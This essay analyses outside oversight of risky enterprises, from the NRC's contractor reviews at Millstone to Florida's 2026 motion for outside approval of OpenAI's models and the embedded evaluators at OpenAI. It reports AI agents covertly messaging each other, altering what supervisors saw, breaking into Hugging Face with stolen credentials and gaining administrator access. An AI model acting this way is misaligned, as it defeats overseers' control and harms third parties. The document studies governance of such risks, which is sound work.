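The second order, on 24 October 1996, required the company to write a plan for handling safety complaints and preventing retaliation, and to hire an outside organisation to oversee the plan. As before, the company proposed and paid the contractor, Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC had to approve the firm and its methods. The firm could not use anyone who had been directly involved in the activities it would oversee. Its staff had free access to the site and had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every three months.

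The order also required Little Harbor to encourage any worker who brought it a safety concern to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker would do neither, Little Harbor itself had to report the concern to the NRC. It had to protect the worker's identity, though not from the NRC.

Little Harbor wrote a list of 12 attributes of a good safety culture, because it had no equivalent of an engineering drawing to compare the workplace with. It interviewed employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998, watched daily work and reviewed the company's programmes. It then used the list to judge whether the company met four criteria for restart that the company had set for itself.

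In the summer of 1997, after Little Harbor had started work, managers disciplined two contractors in the department that maintained motor-operated valves. The company later decided the discipline was inappropriate, reversed it, and created a board to review serious disciplinary decisions in advance. In January 1999, the NRC was still considering penalties over possible retaliation in that department.

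The company's count of trouble spots in its workforce fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998, but it had meanwhile stopped listing problems that it caught early. NRC staff noted that the count might no longer be a useful measure. They formed their own view by sending a team to Millstone and reading 18 complaint files, but said they relied "considerably" on Little Harbor. In April 1998 Little Harbor judged the company's performance acceptable for restart.

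### The commissioners decide

The contractors' approval was not enough to restart a reactor. In April 1998 a team of 14 NRC inspectors watched Unit 3's crew prepare it for operation. The inspectors judged the plant broadly ready but found two valves in the wrong position and errors in the records of other valve and breaker settings. They were also concerned about how the operators had performed during the reactor's first heating. The company had to deal with these problems, which were outside Sargent & Lundy's review, before restart.

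The commissioners also heard from the company, the contractors, state and local officials, and members of the public. That spring it emerged that Millstone managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics" in a document called "Focus 98". A local group, the Citizens Awareness Network, petitioned the NRC about the document, and the commissioners arranged a closed briefing for 29 May. On 15 June they authorised the restart of Unit 3, subject to final checks by Callan. He gave permission on 29 June, and the reactor started the next day, with Little Harbor still required to stay.

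In July 1998, after assessing whether Unit 1 was worth running, the company told the NRC that it would close the reactor permanently. The NRC had not refused to allow a restart, but the company would have had to pay for another outside review first, which must have made closure more attractive.

In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for violations at the three reactors. Even at a modest $50 an hour, Sargent & Lundy's review alone would have cost almost four times as much, and the company was also losing income while the reactors produced no electricity. The shutdown therefore cost the company far more than the fine, although its purpose was to keep the reactors safe, not to punish anyone.

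### Doubts about contractors paid by the owner

In February 1997 NRC staff met local people to discuss the choice of Sargent & Lundy. Several objected that the company had chosen Sargent & Lundy and would pay it, and that the firm got much of its income from the nuclear industry. The staff replied that the selection process included checks on bias, and that they had to balance financial independence against the skills the job needed.

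The NRC's checks dealt with the firm's ties to one customer, but could not remove the firm's interest in being hired by other nuclear companies, which might prefer a less critical reviewer. Inspectors looked for signs of this influence and found no attempt by the firm's managers to suppress findings. But they had to ask the firm to reconsider how severely it had rated some defects, and to reissue others it had dismissed as editorial errors.

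POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, accused the NRC of a "pro-industry tilt" and complained that some high-priority safety issues had stayed unresolved for nearly 20 years. If the report was right, NRC approval was a weak safeguard against a contractor friendly to the company. Publicity partly made up for this. Sargent & Lundy posted its findings and the company's answers online within about two working days, and NRC staff held public meetings near the plant about every six weeks.

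Local people also asked the NRC to say in advance which findings would automatically widen the review. After its inspector general raised the issue too, the NRC defined the four levels and described its likely response to each. It refused to make any response automatic, arguing that the engineering was too complex. This left its staff free to call both 22 and 75 defects relatively few.

The ban on later work did not last in Little Harbor's case. In December 1998 the company said it wanted to keep the firm as a consultant once the October order ended. NRC staff did not object, according to Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's*. They considered the firm suitably critical, and some local people wanted it to stay. One commissioner supported the idea in a vote published by the NRC (1999), mentioning recent concerns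 raised by the inspector general. The commissioners agreed to end the order in March 1999. Keeping a trusted observer at Millstone was sensible, but the ban was meant to stop a contractor from writing lenient reports in the hope of future work, and a contractor that expects the regulator to waive such a ban has less reason to be tough.

### Why the outsider did not make the decision

Sargent & Lundy and Parsons had to check whether the reactors matched their licences and whether the company's repairs had worked, which are questions suited to engineers. The NRC decided how much remaining risk was acceptable and settled disputes. At Unit 2, Parsons and the company twice disagreed about what the licence meant, and the NRC sided with the company both times. A court-appointed receiver would have had to run the reactors, find the defects and decide when to restart, with less expertise than the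 NRC and perhaps with nobody checking the work.

Keeping the reactors off also made delay expensive for the company, which lost money every month. At Rikers, the jails stayed open through nine years of critical reports, and it was mostly prisoners who suffered from the city's slowness. Millstone's owner had promised the NRC in 1992 to improve its operating procedures, but the work dragged on for years. In 1998 Callan reported that the procedures had improved substantially over the previous two years, while the reactors were off.

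After a serious incident, a similar rule could keep an AI model out of use until an outside assessor had tested the repairs and a regulator had approved its return. AI developers already let some assessors examine their models, but the assessor would need a written standard as specific as a reactor's licence, and the regulator would need expertise and the legal power to keep the model out of use. The developer should also have to finish its own search for faults before anyone chose which parts to test. At Millstone Unit 3, the owner finished its search before most of the sample was chosen.

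Time would be a bigger problem than it was at Millstone. Unit 3 was still worth restarting after 27 months, but an AI model would probably be obsolete by then. A developer could abandon the model and release a new one with the same faults, unless the order also covered successor models.

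## Florida's request that OpenAI need outside approval for new models

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and an outsider's approval. The order would last until the end of a lawsuit that Florida had filed in June. The requirement would be similar to the one at Millstone, whose owner could not restart a reactor until the NRC agreed. AI developers in the United States need no such permission to train a model. Many of the motion's legal problems arise because the lawsuit was mainly about how ChatGPT interacts with its users, while the requested order would restrict the development of new models.

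### A suit about consumers

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, their chief executive, on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court of Highlands County. Its main claims rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer law that the attorney general can enforce on the public's behalf. The state also alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. It seeks damages, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

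Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy while hiding its faults. It says advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business never warn viewers that its answers can be wrong. It also alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected children's data. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Uthmeier had already opened a criminal investigation in April over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose suspect allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand.

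The complaint asks the court to stop these practices "in the State of Florida". The order that drew the most attention in June would have barred OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint cites a federal law on children's online privacy. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), the state replied on 10 July that all its claims were under Florida law. Cannon sent the case back to Highlands County in September, and the state filed its motion soon afterwards. The case had been in federal court for most of the summer, when OpenAI's agents caused the trouble that the motion describes.

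### The six requests

WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists what the state wants the judge to order. OpenAI would have to:

- halt work on any new AI model that lacks "independent, third-party safety guardrails and approval";
- keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT;
- check users' ages reliably, and get a parent's provable consent before gathering data from anyone under 13;
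- drop its advertising claims about ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and show a warning about the risks at every login;
- prevent ChatGPT from claiming that it feels, thinks or is conscious, and from speaking in the first person;
- give up techniques that draw out conversations to hold users' attention.

Accounts of the request differ on whether OpenAI would need outside approval for new models. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* mentions third-party approval. But in the video that Uthmeier posted the same day, he spoke only of "independent safety guardrails", and FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* refers to outside safeguards. An approval requirement would give an outsider a veto over new models. A guardrail could be a filter or monitoring system that another firm builds,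 and OpenAI's managers would still decide whether to train the model.

### The evidence from the summer

Most of the motion's evidence on new models comes from incidents that OpenAI disclosed after June. The state describes an earlier stage of the Hugging Face attack that helps its case for outside approval. From May 2026, OpenAI was training agents to keep trying to finish a task even when there was no legitimate way to do so. Groups of agents found that they could break into an internal program called Artifactory. They used it to send each other advice and eventually reached the internet. Nobody noticed for weeks, until the agents sent so many messages that the system crashed.

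OpenAI fixed the weakness the earlier agents had used and launched a new group of agents on 8 July. The new agents soon rediscovered how to exchange messages and found ways to change what their human supervisors saw. More than 500 of them then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. Another group later gained full administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. If this account is right, and if OpenAI had disclosed what happened in May, an outsider with a veto would have had good reason to ask before 8 July whether OpenAI had stopped agents from messaging each other or had only fixed one flaw.

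The motion also covers an intrusion into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it used a routine inbox for such reports. WPTV says the site held private healthcare information, while Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, calls it the portal for Medicare statistics, which sounds less sensitive. In May, OpenAI's agents disrupted RubyGems, a service for software developers, but researchers did not reveal that the agents were OpenAI's until September. By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed several dozen incidents, including attempts to break into the U.S. Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

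Uthmeier relies heavily on warnings from inside the company. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce it enough. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for broader interventions. Altman told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of them.

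Florida overstates these remarks in its motion when it treats them as an endorsement of its request and argues that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Altman's test doesn't specify who judges whether the case for a model is strong enough, and he had not offered to give that decision to someone chosen by a Florida court. New York City agreed for years that its jails needed reform while opposing an outside manager, and a company can likewise accept a principle while opposing the person appointed to apply it.

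### OpenAI's pause

On 25 September, three days before the motion, OpenAI said that training and tool use for its most capable models remained paused after an agent got through a gap in its training environment and reached a public chatbot. After the motion, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. He also said the company wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", and it offered to work with Florida and other states on them.

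No outlet appears to have reported a hearing or ruling on the request, or a written opposition from OpenAI, by the end of November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as the latest event in the case. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a long article about the state's campaign against technology companies, mentioned the request in late October but reported no decision.

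OpenAI's defense against separate federal suits over the Florida State University shooting suggests how it is likely to respond to Florida. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company argues in those suits that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information for a crime, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported that OpenAI had also asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits. These arguments would help OpenAI against Florida's claims of defective design but are less useful against the charge that its advertising was misleading.

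### What Florida must prove before trial

A Florida judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff will probably win, would suffer irreparable harm without one and could not be adequately compensated with money. The injunction must also serve the public interest. Uthmeier argues that he needs to prove only that the state will probably win, because the consumer act expressly authorises injunctions and the state is using its police powers to enforce the act. Florida's appeals courts have accepted similar arguments from public bodies, so he may well be right. A judge can also excuse the state from posting security against the company's losses, a sum that could be enormous if the injunction halted OpenAI's development.

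The state would still need good evidence. According to Piedmont Exedra, a federal judge refused Elon Musk an injunction against OpenAI in March 2025 partly because Musk relied on hearsay and media reports, some of which the company's sworn statements contradicted. Florida's motion also uses press reports, including one about tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. But its best evidence is OpenAI's own disclosures and its leaders' public statements, and courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's statements against it. OpenAI could reply that Christiano was giving a personal opinion.

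The pause makes an order seem less urgent, since OpenAI has already stopped the most worrying work, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that stopping would be ruinous. The state's best reply on urgency is that OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes, and that this was its second pause in less than three months.

### From misleading advertisements to training

The consumer act applies to trade or commerce, which it defines as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services. Training a model in a research environment doesn't obviously fit that definition, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any product or service that a Floridian had bought.

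Florida can answer that OpenAI's research and its consumer product belong to one business. By default, OpenAI uses people's ChatGPT conversations to improve the product, so Floridians supply some of the training data. The models OpenAI is developing now will probably run ChatGPT later. In one incident in the motion, agents took 53 images from ChatGPT users and posted them online, which directly injured consumers. And if OpenAI calls its product safe while one of its directors doubts that the company can control its models, the alleged deception is partly about how OpenAI develops them.

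These points connect training with consumers, but they don't explain why a court should halt training. A judge can forbid OpenAI to make false claims about safety, or to release a new model in Florida if it would be dangerous in users' hands. To justify going further, the state would have to argue that an uncontrolled agent could attack a hospital or a bank in Florida even if nobody in the state used ChatGPT. That is plausible after the summer of 2026, but an argument about public danger fits the state's nuisance claim better than its consumer claim, and Uthmeier relies on the consumer act to avoid having to prove irreparable harm.

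### A Florida order and a California company

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but the Florida Attorney General's complaint asserts jurisdiction over it because ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including thousands in Highlands County. That is probably enough for a Florida court to hear claims about what OpenAI did to those users, but it is a weaker basis for regulating how the company trains models in other states.

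A court with authority over a company can order it to do things outside the state. The consumer act's statement that an injunction is "effective throughout the state" therefore doesn't necessarily confine the order to Florida, though Tom's Hardware doubts that the order could have force elsewhere. The Constitution is a more serious obstacle. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. OpenAI could argue that training a model without outside approval is lawful in California, and that a judge in Highlands County has no authority to forbid it.

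Florida would have a better case if it asked for control over its own market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork eaten in California came from farms in other states. Florida could ask the judge to bar OpenAI from offering a model in the state unless an outsider had approved its development. OpenAI might then seek approval for every model to avoid losing millions of customers.

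OpenAI might also withhold its newest models from Florida and keep training them. An order limited to sales in Florida is the version most likely to survive an appeal, but it would do the least about the incidents in the motion. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, for example, because those agents were running inside OpenAI.

Other states could add to the problem. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). In October Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its own consumer law, repeating some of Florida's accusations almost word for word (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). If several states won approval requirements, OpenAI might face outsiders who disagree about the same training run. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for one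 light national standard instead of fifty conflicting ones, but an executive order can't by itself cancel a state's consumer law.

Judge Cannon's decision gives Florida only limited help with this request. She found that federal law had not displaced the state's claims so completely that they belonged in federal court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims or remedies.

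### Saying what OpenAI may not do

A Florida injunction, like a federal one, must be specific and understandable without reference to another document. The order would need to define "new AI model" so that OpenAI's staff knew which activities it covered. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, and developers also adjust existing models, connect them to new tools and train small ones for experiments. "Guardrails" is also unclear, because it can mean anything from a filter on a chatbot's answers to a locked-down network.

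Judges have criticised loosely worded requests against OpenAI before. In February 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers faulted Musk's filings as vague and broad, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). In contrast, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) describes a clear injunction that barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo", or anything confusingly similar, for features of its Sora video generator. The US District Court for the Northern District of California had first granted the company Cameo a *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) in November 2025, and it issued the longer injunction less than three months later.

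Florida can fairly answer that the judge doesn't have to adopt its wording and could instead set a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, and exempt minor changes to existing models. Alsup's first proposals for PG&E were unworkable too, and the parties later helped write conditions the company could follow. OpenAI itself used the category "most capable models" to define its pause, so it presumably has some way of telling its staff which models those are, and the judge could order it to produce the list.

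### Who would approve a model

Press accounts of the motion do not identify an approver or a standard for approval. The judge would have to decide who chooses the outside approver, who pays and what happens if OpenAI disagrees with a refusal. A judge can delegate only so much of a decision, so the court would at least have to hear appeals.

Florida's most tempting option is to take its standard from Altman's words at the Security Council. It could propose that OpenAI show an independent expert an extremely strong case that people can keep a model under control. OpenAI could hardly call its own chief executive's test unreasonable, but two honest experts could apply it to the same model and disagree, because it has no criteria for what evidence makes a case extremely strong. Unlike Millstone's contractors, Florida's approver would have no licence to consult and no regulator to settle disputes.

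A narrower request would be easier to defend. The motion describes fairly concrete failures, such as agents that could message each other in secret, reach the internet and change what their supervisors saw. An outsider could test whether OpenAI had fixed these failures before it resumed training, and a judge could review the results. Such a test would not address the hardest question, whether a very capable model is safe to build at all, but it would still have been useful in July.

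### Free speech

The First Amendment makes courts especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens. OpenAI has already invoked free speech in the Florida State University litigation, where a widow replied that it does not protect the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In the state's case, OpenAI could argue that a model expresses its developers' choices about how to answer people. On that view, a ban on developing models without approval resembles a ban on publishing books without a licence.

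The law on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is unsettled. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not prepared to hold that it does. She was ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide. Her early ruling doesn't bind the judge in Highlands County, who sits in a different court.

The state's best answer is that it objects to what the models do, not to any idea they express. Breaking into a computer is not protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech but still upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. The same reasoning could support an order about agents that hack other companies.

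That answer works best for an order with clear criteria. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a permit scheme for newspaper racks because it let a mayor refuse permits for almost any reason. If Florida's approver could reject a model without applying a stated standard, OpenAI would have a good argument that the arrangement was unconstitutional for the same reason.

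Some of the other requests involve speech more directly. States can forbid false advertising, so Florida has a fairly strong case against claims that ChatGPT is safe. A rule against ChatGPT using the word "I" would be much harder to defend, because it would dictate ChatGPT's wording even when nothing in its output is false. A judge who granted only some of the six requests might well refuse the one about new models.

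### Whether the judge could appoint a receiver

None of Florida's six requests is for a receiver, though a court may appoint one under section 501.207 of the Florida Statutes. That section lets the attorney general sue to stop violations of the consumer act. In such a case, the court may also appoint a magistrate, Florida's name for an official much like a special master, and freeze or seize assets. The statute connects these powers with reimbursing the consumers or government bodies that the violation harmed.

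A typical receivership would involve a fraudulent business that might hide its money before customers got it back. The receiver could take control of the accounts, preserve the funds and pay claims. OpenAI, by contrast, is a large company with a known location, and the state's complaint about training is not that money will disappear.

Under the same provision, a court may also place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities, order an enterprise to be reorganised or even dissolved, and grant other appropriate relief. The list is not exhaustive, so Florida could argue that a court may appoint a receiver with power over OpenAI's training decisions, but that would stretch language that lawmakers seem to have written with refunds in mind. Florida would also face the usual objection that the judge had not yet tried anything milder. Both Boston judges appointed receivers after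 seeing officials fail to carry out earlier orders, but so far no court has given OpenAI an order on this subject.

The power to restrict future activities supports Florida's request better than the receivership clause does. A magistrate could also be useful, because a judge who knew little about AI could ask one to hear the technical evidence and recommend terms. The statute lets the court charge the magistrate's expenses to a company that has violated the act or is likely to.

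### Smaller orders that courts have considered

Judges have been more willing to interfere with OpenAI's operations when the order was simple. On 10 April 2026 a woman known as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for emergency protection (Edelson PC, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application*, 2026). She alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She wanted OpenAI to cut off his access, prevent him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026).

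Three days later Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May. OpenAI had already suspended the account, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order stopped the company from reversing a decision it had made voluntarily. Florida could ask for a similar order on OpenAI's training pause. That order would start from a restriction that OpenAI had already found workable, though the judge would still need to say when the company could apply to resume training.

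A 2025 order in a copyright case brought by the New York Times affected far more people, including a vast number who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. On 13 May, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until 26 September. The judge could change a company-wide practice with a short order because she only had to tell OpenAI to stop deleting possible evidence.

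Some of the burden fell on users, whose deleted chats stayed on OpenAI's servers. The court later ordered the company to give the news publishers 20 million chat logs. In its December objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the disclosure was out of proportion to the needs of the case and that the court had given users' privacy too little weight. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had commercial reasons to resist, but its argument about users, who were not parties to the case, had some merit. A halt to new models would also affect many people outside the case, including customers waiting for better tools and anyone whom a dangerous model might harm.

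The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, made a request closer to Florida's when they sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint sought age checks, parental controls, automatic refusals when a user asks about methods of suicide, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The monitor would have checked whether OpenAI had put specific safeguards in place, without deciding which models it could build. This would transfer much less power than Florida wants, but it avoids the problem of the missing standard because the order itself would list what the monitor had to check.

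In March 2026 a Vermont Superior Court judge refused to issue an emergency order stopping OpenAI from altering its model (*Entry Regarding Motion*, 2026). The plaintiff, who had filed the motions himself, claimed to have identified four "entities", and the judge ruled the day after he filed. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would treat a state's request supported by OpenAI's own incident reports.

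Musk's case is more instructive because he also tried to block a major corporate decision before trial, in his case OpenAI's plan to become a profit-making company. Gonzalez Rogers refused his request on 4 March 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), finding that he had not shown he was likely to win. OpenAI (2025) welcomed that finding. The journalist Garrison Lovely, quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, thought the judge had doubted Musk's right to sue but had signalled that the central claim might have merit if the right plaintiff brought it. Florida's right to sue is less open to doubt, because the consumer act names the attorney general as an enforcer.

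OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, before Musk's case reached trial. A jury heard evidence in the spring of 2026, but Musk did not win Altman's removal, which he had sought, and Altman was still chief executive when he spoke at the Security Council that September. By the time of the trial, a court could only have tried to undo the restructuring. Florida's motion has the same timing problem. If OpenAI decides its safeguards are good enough and resumes training before the judge rules, an approval requirement would come too late for that model unless the judge also ordered the company to stop partway through.

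## Control by agreement at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee could stop it from releasing a new model. This was eleven months before Florida asked a judge to require outside approval of OpenAI's new models. The two attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. Neither state had to prove that OpenAI had broken the law. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit, so it is less independent of OpenAI than a receiver or a regulator.

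### What the safety committee can stop

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it instead kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out Delaware's conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains California's, which are nearly the same.

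Under both agreements, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in model development and deployment across the whole enterprise. It can require the business to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without that last provision, managers could answer any objection by citing a test result. California also obtained a promise that the business and the nonprofit would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because a release must wait for the committee's consent, even if the committee is slow to act.

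Neither state's terms mention halting a training run or halting the internal use of a model. This omission matters because OpenAI had not yet released the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The power to require "mitigation measures" is probably broad enough to cover both, but OpenAI has not published the contract or how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that checks OpenAI's compliance with the two agreements, asked the company in September to disclose the relevant wording.

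The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's suit in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its questions before a final review had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented any harm, because they don't know which models were affected or what worried the committee.

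### Directors on both boards

Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every board meeting of the business and receives the information its directors regularly get. In September 2026 every other nonprofit director also sat on the board of the business. The agreements required OpenAI to name one more nonprofit-only director by late October 2026, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet done so. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but they joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

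Because the same people sit on both boards, the agreements try to limit what they may consider. On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Directors who sit on both boards also take annual training on their duties. The rule protects a director who wants to give up revenue for safety, but it is hard to enforce. A director who is worried about revenue can usually justify the same vote by citing the mission, for example by arguing that the company must stay ahead of less careful competitors.

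Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly counters Weissman's claim. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and the advocates found no public evidence that it has its own staff to oversee the business. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face, and its approval right is of little use for decisions it never hears about.

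### What the attorneys general can see and enforce

The attorneys general obtained more rights to information than decision-making rights. Under the memorandum, California's attorney general can meet senior managers every quarter and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. OpenAI must send him the committee's approval contract and any material amendments, and notify him before materially changing the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the business's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review these transactions at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

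Neither of them can approve or reject a model. Even for the transactions that need 21 days' notice, California gets time to object but no veto, so it would have to ask a court to intervene.

The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It lists no penalties. Breaking it, unlike breaking a consent decree, is not contempt of court. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had halted, California would therefore have to sue for breach and persuade a judge to order the model withdrawn.

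California's promise not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having given it complete and accurate information. A serious omission could reopen the matter, although a judge would be reluctant to undo a restructuring that investors had relied on for a year or more.

Private citizens would find it hard to enforce the memorandum. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records that in April 2025 California refused to grant Musk and Shivon Zilis relator status, which would have let them sue in the attorney general's name. The state could refuse others too, so enforcement depends mostly on two elected officials. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to an earlier update from Not For Private Gain. In May 2026 a coalition that included the Economic Security Project asked her California counterpart,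 Rob Bonta, to evaluate whether OpenAI's compliance was protecting the nonprofit's independence.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI on different grounds. His two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and the defendants include the nonprofit itself. He likely chose these grounds partly because unfair competition law carries penalties of $2,500 per violation, and partly because the state can argue about what OpenAI did without proving what its directors were considering.

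Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about similar incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If so, a year of promised meetings had not given the state all the information it wanted. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

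### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On the day of California's lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
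| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Tied to that run | Public reporting planned |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Continuing collaboration | Lessons and findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

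Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Apollo gets selected models, including unreleased ones, along with versions saved during training, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its findings.

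Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

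METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying and will see sampled records of what the model did. It had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, wider study of OpenAI's monitoring systems but have not settled its scope. Transluce gets selected models, the alignment tests and their results, and safety documents. Its planned second visit would also cover how test results inform release decisions, the closest any of the four comes to the decisions themselves.

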